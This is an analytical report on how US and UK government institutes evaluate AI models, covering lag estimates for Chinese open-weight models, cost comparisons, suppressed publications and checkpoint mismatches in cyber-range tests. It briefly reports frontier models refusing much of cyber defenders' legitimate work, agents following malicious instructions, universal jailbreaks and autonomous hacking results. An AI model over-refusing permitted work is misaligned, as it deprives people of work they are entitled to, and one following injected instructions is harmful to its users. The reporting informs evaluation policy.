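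DeepSeek reported 90.1% on GPQA-Diamond, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, and CAISI got 90%, which it used to confirm that it was running the model correctly. The gap was larger on SWE-Bench Verified, where DeepSeek reported 80.6% and CAISI 74%. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, agent software and token budget. This affects the estimated lag less than the score, because CAISI tested the American models in the same way.

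Most of the disagreement is about which tests to use. In DeepSeek's results, V4 Pro beat every model it was compared with on one competitive programming benchmark. CAISI found the large gaps on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. A company has an obvious reason to choose flattering benchmarks. Training on tasks that resemble public tests would also produce this pattern, as would a real difference in ability that the easier public tests can't detect. CAISI's results don't show which explanation is right.

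### The cost comparison

CAISI also compared the cost of using V4 Pro with that of an American model. It excluded every US model that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks compared, costing between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, and left out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons.

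One objection is that this rule selects a cheap American rival. It also excludes models by price per token, although a model with expensive tokens may need fewer of them to finish a task. Neither V4 Pro nor GPT-5.4 mini was cheaper for every kind of token. V4 Pro cost more than twice as much for new input, but less than a fifth as much for stored input it had already processed, which helps agents that keep rereading their own work.

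In CAISI's defence, a buyer who wants a model of a certain quality would also look for a cheap one, and CAISI stated its rule openly. DeepSeek mostly came out ahead, even though being compared with a cheap rival made that harder.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI chose its reference models by hacking ability and matched V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. That made V4 Pro about 98% cheaper in the British comparison, whereas it was at most 53% cheaper in the American one.

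### Private tests and political framing

Outsiders can't check PortBench because they don't have the tasks. The usual reason for not publishing tasks is that developers could train on them. The results are somewhat reassuring. V4 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench, so CAISI doesn't seem to have built a test that only Chinese models find hard. The gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on PortBench is also similar to the gap on ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI didn't write.

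CAISI could answer much of this criticism without revealing the tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish results for each question, not just totals. For PortBench, CAISI could number the tasks and publish each model's result on each one. Outsiders could then refit the statistical model, try the two-parameter version, or check whether a few unusual tasks account for the gap.

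The political criticism dates from September 2025, when CAISI published an evaluation of three earlier DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* opens with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's claim that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The best American model led on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software and hacking, where the gap was largest. The security results were better evidence of danger than this gap, since trailing on benchmarks doesn't make a model dangerous to use. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions.

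A minister's slogan doesn't change the measurements, and CAISI has since published results that suit the slogan less well. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Seven months later, it reported that DeepSeek's newer model was usually the cheaper one. This is decent evidence that CAISI doesn't adjust its numbers to please the department. It is weaker evidence that CAISI chooses its subjects independently, since President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models.

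The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It points out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between the US and China, while an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant one. The chart and the index could disagree without either being slanted. An increase from 90% to 95% is the same size in percentage points as an increase from 50% to 55%, but it is almost four times as large on CAISI's scale, which is based on odds. A gap can therefore stay constant on an index of average scores and still widen on CAISI's scale.

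The eight-month figure is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. There is weaker evidence that the gap is widening than that it exists.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In July 2026 the two governments published three more assessments of Chinese open-weight models. The table includes the May result for comparison. The gaps for CAISI's GLM-5.2 results come from the release dates of the models CAISI named as similar.

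| Tester | Model and subject | Similar to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro, five domains | GPT-5 (August 2025) | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, four domains | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
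| AISI | V4 Pro, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro, The Last Ones | worse than Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | over 7 months |

CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind and GLM-5.2 was six months behind, but it changed its tests in between, so the drop isn't good evidence that China was catching up. The 15 benchmarks used for the GLM-5.2 estimate don't include ARC-AGI-2, one of the three on which V4 Pro did worst, and CAISI didn't explain why. V4 Pro might also have had a shorter lag on the July tests used for GLM-5.2.

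Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2 also contrasted with the model's result on a private test. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, where the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in May. Small choices in testing affected other results. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

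CAISI and AISI both found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI fitted a separate statistical model to several hacking benchmarks, while AISI compared success rates on 70 of its own tasks, with five attempts at each. AISI chose the same comparison models when it raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, so the four-month figure doesn't seem to depend on the low token limit.

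AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is less certain for V4 Pro. On the range The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out. V4 Pro's lag on that range must therefore be longer than seven months. AISI treats its range comparisons as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges, but the ranges are closer to a real attack than its other tests.

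AISI measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. It presents the shorter gap of 2026 as a warning that defenders may have only a few months before abilities now confined to closed models become available without safeguards. This inference needs care, because the lag measures how long ago the frontier was where open models are now, and doesn't predict how long they will take to reach today's frontier. AISI made the same point about the large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, a jump GLM-5.2 had not matched.

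The joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 gave no figure in months. Moonshot released the model on 16 July but hadn't yet published the weights, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran only some of their tests because of how the company hosted it. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The estimate therefore has a wider margin of error than those for other models and reflects only one type of hacking.

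Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Six days earlier, CAISI had reported a score of 21% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, and it didn't explain the difference.

Kimi K3's results on The Last Ones support two estimates of how far it lags behind other models, one of five months and one of three. It reached step 17 on average, close to the 16 steps that AISI reported for Opus 4.6, which was five months older. It also completed the range once in ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The five-month estimate is probably the better guide, because one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

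These comparisons also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* was reporting estimates of three to nine months for the gap.

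### What outsiders can repeat

Open weights make these reports easier to check than most government evaluations. CAISI downloaded V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. Anyone with enough computing power can do the same without permission from DeepSeek or Z.ai, and neither company can alter the copies that others already have. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights too. Outsiders can now run tests that the institutes couldn't run in July.

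Repeating a test still requires the same settings. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to offer that version to its customers, and it reproduced two of the company's published scores. CAISI also published its token budgets and named its agent software, which is free to use. A laboratory that got a different score on a public benchmark could therefore look for the cause.

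The American models' results are harder to reproduce. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. The developers can also change or withdraw these models. Outsiders can't run PortBench or the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks either, and those are the two tests where V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 the most. Someone who repeats only the public part of the May evaluation could therefore get a shorter lag than CAISI did, even if neither made a mistake.

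## Who decides whether a government evaluation is published

By 5 May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that developers hadn't released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST's list of the centre's releases up to early June shows only four reports on named models: the two joint reports of 2024 and two on DeepSeek models. The list may be missing a report or two, but most of the results clearly stayed inside government.

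The published share may be even smaller than four in forty. NIST wrote of "more than 40 such evaluations" just after describing tests under its agreements with developers. CAISI could download DeepSeek's models without an agreement, so the count may not include its evaluations of them. In that case, the public has seen two results out of more than forty, both from 2024.

AISI had tested over 30 models by December 2025. Until then it had "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies", according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the Trends Report, AISI published selected pooled results, often without naming the models. For example, it compared the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 40 times as much effort to find a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats refusals across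 many kinds of harmful request) for one as for the other. AISI named neither system, so customers couldn't use the finding to choose the safer one.

The British government promised regular editions of the Trends Report, citing transparency and public understanding (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). A later minister could drop this policy.

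### Who can stop or change a report

The developer has the first say, through its access agreement with the institute. The full agreements aren't public. According to NIST, the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing before and after release, including in classified environments. Developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and staff from other agencies may take part in the testing. NIST said the agreements were meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements and give the government a clear picture of AI capabilities, but it didn't mention informing the public.

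The British government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these are general, non-binding statements of cooperation, not testing contracts. Outsiders therefore don't know whether a developer can ask for changes to a draft, delay a report or block it.

Developers often see findings before the public does. The institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial results before the 2024 releases, and AISI told OpenAI about the July incident a day before both published their accounts. A company that sees findings early can fix a vulnerability or point out that the testers used the wrong settings. It can also argue for softer wording, and readers of the final report can't tell whether it did.

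A developer can also publish a government's findings. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none that CAISI discovered. CAISI may have found nothing that AISI had missed, its findings may have been classified, or the companies may have left them out.

Security officials may then object to particular details or to the whole report. Results from a classified test are secret from the start, so the centre could publish them only if someone with the authority to declassify them agreed.

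Finally, politicians and their advisers can intervene. Neither institute has published a rule that protects its reports from a political veto. There is no public evidence that a British minister has blocked an AISI report. In the United States, White House officials reportedly blocked a series of evaluation reports.

### The American halt

In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed the centre's announcement of its new testing agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported. White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times based on unnamed sources. Commercial news wires had already copied the announcement, so its figure of 40 evaluations is still available.

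President Trump signed the order in June. It asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but they could refuse. Trump had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

About a week after the signing, the Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. A White House spokeswoman said only that the administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. The centre kept testing models internally.

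The Journal's sources described a struggle over who controls testing, not an attempt to suppress a particular result. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted evaluations to give more weight to security. Other officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. OpenAI sided with the centre and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities.

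Yet CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, having finished it on 8 July, and the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. The officials may have made exceptions, or the instruction may have covered only models that American companies had supplied. The second explanation fits both reports, because the models were Chinese and their weights were open or promised.

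The two July reports also differ in whether they name the American models. CAISI named Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 among those in its GLM-5.2 tests. Six days later, the institutes compared Kimi K3 with what Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, calls "top, unnamed US models". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American models' averages as 76.2% on ExploitBench and 28.5 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. These averages show how far behind Kimi K3 was, but not which American company's model was best at hacking or how far apart the American models were.

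By the beginning of August the White House had finished a framework for reviewing new models under the June order, but the framework was still confidential in September. CBS News reported that neither the administration nor the companies had to release the results of a review or even say whether they had taken part. The public learned that GPT-6 Astra had been reviewed because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it. He called the process "productive", which doesn't reveal what the reviewers found.

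Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. On 8 November the Associated Press (AP) wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared this would lead the centre to alter or mute findings that the technology industry disliked. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

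The accounts from June, July and November are compatible if the centre published its last report on a named model in July. Its web page supports this, since the GLM-5.2 assessment was still under "News and Updates" in late November. But "stopped publishing" is slightly too broad, because the centre did publish some work on test methods in the autumn.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that on 28 October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions, developed with the centre, about chemical procedures that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The government had chosen the subject, but Scale tested about 30 frontier models and published the results. The models typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. They mostly answered even when they identified a question as one that might have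 a harmful use.

Then, on 24 November, the centre asked for comments on its own draft guide to measuring uplift, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments are open until 22 February. A guide like this can help outsiders judge future evaluations, but it doesn't contain results for any particular model.

### AISI's lost access

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, without having given AISI access. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

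Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee much the same, adding that AISI still had early access to other leading models, including GPT-6 Astra. Neither statement gives Anthropic's reason for limiting access to U.S. organizations, and Bloomberg reported that the company gave AISI no explanation. British officials quoted by the Financial Times saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

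Later that month, the refusals began to look like government policy. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads, had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, neither company replied to requests for confirmation.

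A senior American official, explaining the delay to Politico, said that the government wanted time to secure American systems before foreign partners saw the models. The official also said that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The security argument is reasonable if the delay is short, since when a model can find flaws in widely used software, the people who run that software need to fix them before someone exploits them. But Britain uses much of the same software, and a British tester might find a flaw that the Americans had missed.

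The claim about every new model is harder to reconcile with AISI's early access to Astra. Both can be true if American officials finished reviewing Astra before AISI received it. The policy would then have determined who tests first, and AISI would lose days or weeks of access rather than all of it. Even a short delay matters, because AISI might not be able to report a problem before the model goes on sale.

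On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* called this a reversal of the American requirement for White House approval. Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together.

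Narayan didn't list all the models, so it isn't clear whether AISI had gained access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also points out that British ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it kept access to at least OpenAI's newest models.

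The episode gives AISI a new reason to be careful about what it publishes. AISI already depended on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests, and it now also depends on that of the US government, which has halted similar reports at home and could ask those companies to withhold models again. AISI still published the Zero Energy result on 1 December, so it hasn't stopped publishing, at least about hacking.

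### What the law requires

Several governments now make AI developers publish information about risk. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act follows much of California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

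| | Developers must publish | Developers must tell officials | Officials must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model | Serious incidents, and assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | A yearly anonymised report on incidents, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Information about their safety protocols | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Yearly reports from a new state office |
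| EU code of practice | Summaries of their safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Full model reports, and serious incidents | No duty to publish results of official tests |

None of these requires a government institute to publish an evaluation or guarantees that a developer will publish one on the institute's behalf. Under SB 53, a large developer has to disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in its risk assessments and summarise the results of those assessments, but it doesn't have to attach an outside tester's report. If an institute tests a model separately, for example after release, the summary may not cover its findings.

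SB 53 also allows developers to redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Neither AISI nor the American centre has a comparable duty to tell the public that it is withholding something.

Some of the most useful information about companies' internal use of their models goes only to officials. Companies can use a model for months in their own research before they sell it, and an accident or a theft could do harm during that time. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The state's public records law doesn't cover these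 summaries, so journalists can't get them through a records request. The public has only the developer's safety framework, which explains in general terms how the developer manages the risks of internal use.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself to check compliance or investigate a serious risk. Unlike AISI, it doesn't need the developer's voluntary cooperation. However, the Act doesn't require the office to publish its findings, and it protects companies' confidential information.

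No US law set out the centre's responsibilities as of July 2026, Transformer reported. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would do so and raise the centre's funding to $20 million. A statute would make it harder for a White House to sideline the centre, but only an explicit duty to publish would settle whether its reports are released. AISI has no statute of its own either.

Freedom of information laws in both countries let people ask for government documents, including test results. But the laws have exemptions for national security and confidential business information, and a report on a company's unreleased model could fall under either. A requester also has to suspect that a document exists, which is difficult when the government doesn't list the models it has tested.

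### The case for keeping results secret

A report might include details that would help attackers, such as an unpatched flaw in a browser or which steps in making a toxin a model got right. Publishing these details to inform the public would do harm, but some of an institute's best findings will always contain them. The risk is greatest in biology and chemistry, because the human body's weaknesses can't be patched the way software can.

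Publishing can also spoil a held-out test. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that the company kept DualChem's data private so that no model would have seen it. A detailed account of how a model solved a cyber range could reveal the range's layout to the next model's developers, and a range like Zero Energy takes months to replace.

These two arguments are good reasons to remove details, but seldom to withhold a whole report. AISI could publish the success rates on Zero Energy without giving readers the network. It could report a flaw in a product after the manufacturer had fixed it. A score alone is sometimes sensitive, for instance if a terrorist group could use it to choose which model to try to jailbreak. Even then, AISI could say that it had tested the model and was withholding the score.

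A stronger argument for general secrecy is that developers will be less open with the government if they expect the results to be published. Their cooperation is voluntary, so a company that expected a damaging report could allow less time for testing, supply an older checkpoint or refuse to take part. The government might then learn less about every model, even if the public learned more about a few tests.

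Outsiders can't easily measure how often publication has this effect, because they don't know what companies would otherwise have shared. OpenAI continued to supply models after AISI published unflattering results on Astra's supply-chain attacks, which suggests that companies will tolerate some criticism. But OpenAI also benefits from being able to say that governments have tested its models, and a company that cared less about that might react differently.

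### The case for publishing them

Governments are already making large decisions about AI models that the public can't judge without the test results. In June 2026 the United States imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect stopped foreigners from using them. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model in question days before Anthropic took it offline, but its evaluations appear to have had little influence on the decision. If the evaluation had been published, Anthropic's foreign customers could have compared the government's action with its evidence and asked why officials seemed to have paid so little attention to their own experts.

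The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which a federal agency crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. The comparison is imperfect because some AI test results might help someone build a weapon, while crash data don't. But governments do routinely publish unfavourable test results about powerful companies' products. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the AP that decisions about AI safety should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye".

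Publication also exposes mistakes. Without the scores CAISI published, readers could not have seen how much its estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro depended on a few tests. A secret estimate could have the same weakness and still influence policy. Officials from other agencies may check secret work, but they are less likely to look for faults than a rival researcher or the company whose model was evaluated.

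People who defend computer networks also need the results. If AISI had shared the Zero Energy result only within government, a hospital or a small manufacturer would have had less reason to spend money on following the NCSC's advice. Attackers can test what a model can do once it is on sale, so secrecy may leave defenders less well informed than attackers. This argument is weaker for a model that attackers can't get.

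Keeping the framework confidential is especially questionable. CBS News reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, asked the White House to release it. A framework that sets out who tests a model, when, and what the government does with the results needn't contain anything about a particular model's abilities, and the White House could remove the details of the tests before releasing it. Without the framework, the public can't tell whether a company that says it cooperated with the review passed a demanding test or only filled in a form.

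### Why the absence of a report isn't reassuring

Suppose an institute tests 40 models and gets worrying results for 10 of them. It considers most of the worrying results too sensitive to publish, and it releases half of the reassuring ones:

| | Worrying | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 1 | 15 |
| Not published | 9 | 15 |

Only one of the 16 published reports, or about 6%, contains a worrying result. Across all the evaluations the share is 25%, and among the unpublished ones it is almost 38%. In this case, readers should be more concerned about a model without a report than about a typical model with one.

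An institute that wanted to warn the public might do the opposite and publish nine of the ten worrying results but only five of the 30 reassuring ones. Nine of the 14 published results would then be worrying, compared with ten of all 40, so AI would look much more dangerous than it was. Only one of the 26 unpublished results would be worrying, so the lack of a report on a tested model would be mildly reassuring. In both examples, every published result is accurate, and readers are misled only by the choice of which results to publish.

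To learn anything from the absence of a report, a reader therefore needs to know what the institute usually publishes. The American centre's pattern is fairly clear. Since it became CAISI, its reports on named models have been about Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. If the centre doesn't publish reports about American models whether they are dangerous or not, the absence of a report about a new one is no evidence either way. For the same reason, its reports can't show that Chinese models have more security problems than American ones, except where it gave both the same test.

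AISI's publication habits are less clear. It has published several striking results about hacking, and an institute is more likely to notice a striking result than a model that did about as well as the last one. Someone who judged the pace of AI progress only from AISI's posts on individual models might therefore overestimate it. The Trends Report is less prone to this problem because it pools results from many models, though AISI still chose which results to include.

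In biology the bias could run the other way, because AISI has most reason to withhold its most worrying findings. Its few publications on the subject are consistent with models helping attackers very little or a great deal.

The lack of a published report is even harder to interpret when a model is new, because the report may still be coming. AISI published its results on Astra's supply-chain attacks 25 days after the model's release. A developer may also say that a government institute "tested" its new model before the institute has published anything. Even if that is true, customers learn nothing about the model's safety from it, because they don't know what the testers looked for, whether they found it, or whether the developer changed anything afterwards.

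AISI withheld its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 but said so in its report, so readers knew that it had run the tests and that the missing results didn't mean the model had passed. By contrast, the public doesn't know which models the American centre tested in most of its 40 evaluations.

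## When the tested model is not the one the public can use

AISI's April and May 2026 reports on Claude Mythos Preview covered different versions of the model, and hardly anyone outside Anthropic's partner companies could use either one. A test result applies to the model a reader uses only as far as that model resembles the one tested. The testers may have had an early checkpoint, or the developer may offer the tested model only to selected partners, run it only inside the company, or cancel it after testing.

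### Two checkpoints with one name

AISI received the newer checkpoint after its April report and published the results, along with those for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, older checkpoint | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |

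The rise from three successes to six could easily be due to chance rather than a doubling of ability. If the two checkpoints were equally good, all 167,960 ways to spread their nine successes over their 20 attempts at The Last Ones would be equally likely. In 62,120 of those, one checkpoint or the other gets at least six successes. Fisher's exact test therefore gives a p-value of 0.37 (62,120 / 167,960), which means that two equally good checkpoints would differ by this much or more in about 37 of every 100 such comparisons.

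Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, adds some evidence of a real improvement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports 0 successes in 10 attempts for all other models, but doesn't make clear whether that includes the older checkpoint. AISI didn't say how many attempts that checkpoint made. If it also scored 0 of 10, the difference on Cooling Tower alone could also be chance (p about 0.21). On both ranges together, two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap this large only about 7% of the time. That is suggestive, but it is above the 5% threshold that researchers conventionally use.

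The Cooling Tower result matters more because it was a first success. Anyone who took the older checkpoint's failure as reassurance about power stations, despite AISI's caution in April, would have had to reconsider within weeks.

Epoch AI provides better evidence that the checkpoints differ. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found that the newer version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, and the older version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5. Choosing the wrong checkpoint could therefore change a conclusion about the pace of progress by around four months. The index includes AISI's own tests, so it isn't fully independent of AISI's work.

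The shared name also caused a public argument. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking benchmarks, and some people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used the older version of Mythos Preview, so they were accurate only for a version that Anthropic's partners didn't have. Others used the newer version, but on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

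According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave its partners the newer version on 7 April. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* also reports that partners received the checkpoint AISI tested in May. AISI published its first report days after 7 April. If both accounts are right, the partners already had a stronger model when the public read that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

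A capability result from an early checkpoint is usually a lower bound for the released model, because developers keep training a model to improve it. But the released model may score lower if the developer also trained it to refuse more requests or to cost less to run. Results on unprompted behaviour could be off in either direction, because further training can remove unwanted behaviour or create it.

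Evaluators can prevent most of this confusion by briefly stating which version of a model they tested. In November 2025, for instance, AISI described one of the models in its alignment tests as "a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5".

GPT-6.2 Astra is a milder case. OpenAI put the model on public sale in mid-November, before AISI published the Zero Energy result on 1 December, but Diario TI reports that AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November. The $168 cost of a median run is therefore based on the public price of a model tested before the public could buy it. The result is good evidence of the skill of the model on sale, since the test took place only days before the launch, but poor evidence of what a subscriber could get that model to do, since AISI had disabled the safeguards.

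### A model for selected partners

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 companies, according to The Decoder. Many of them joined Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported in April that the US National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing centre had the model, but that CISA, which helps protect the government's civilian networks, did not.

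To repeat AISI's April test, an outsider would need the same checkpoint, the same cyber range and similar agent software. Members of the public had neither the model nor the range. Partners had the model but not AISI's private range, and even with the range they couldn't have repeated the test, because their checkpoint was newer than the one AISI tested.

Partners could still test the model on their own software, and their findings varied. XBOW, a security company, found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers. But Epoch AI reports that the model found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. These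 findings are compatible because people had already searched curl's code unusually thoroughly, including with other AI tools.

Funding also complicates the partners' evidence. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI cautions that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. The increase therefore shows that a well-funded search with Mythos Preview finds many flaws, but not how much of that is due to the model.

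A government result for a restricted model shows that the ability exists and that a known group of organisations has it, but not that an ordinary criminal can use it today. Other developers may soon catch up. GPT-5.5, a publicly released model, matched the older checkpoint's score on The Last Ones within weeks, and the open-weight Kimi K3 completed the range once in July. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open-weight models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. His forecast is based on a lag of four to six months, so it depends on open-weight developers keeping up their recent pace.

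Developers can also sell a model to the public but restrict access to one version of it. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that accepts more hacking requests and is available only to vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained that frontier models refused too much of their work. So when AISI tests Sol with its safeguards off, the result is probably closer to what these defenders can do than to what a normal subscriber can.

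### Models that run only inside the company

Before a launch, a model's developer may be the only organisation that knows what the model can do. In August 2026, OpenAI gave the public an unusual early warning when it wrote about the hacking ability of its unreleased model Astra. The company said it wanted to be transparent about "this potential shift in capabilities". Days later, Axios reported that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities" and that OpenAI was delaying its release.

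"Potential" is weaker than "reached", and the difference mattered under OpenAI's own rules. A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The formal rating came in September with the system card, and AISI's first post on Astra came after that. For most of August, readers therefore had only OpenAI's own tentative statements about the model.

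OpenAI mostly discloses staff use after the fact, as with the employees' coding tasks in the Astra system card. In the launch post for both models, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said that many employees used GPT-6.2 Sol as their default model. It's useful to know that staff rely on these models for ordinary work, but anyone could already buy Sol when OpenAI disclosed this.

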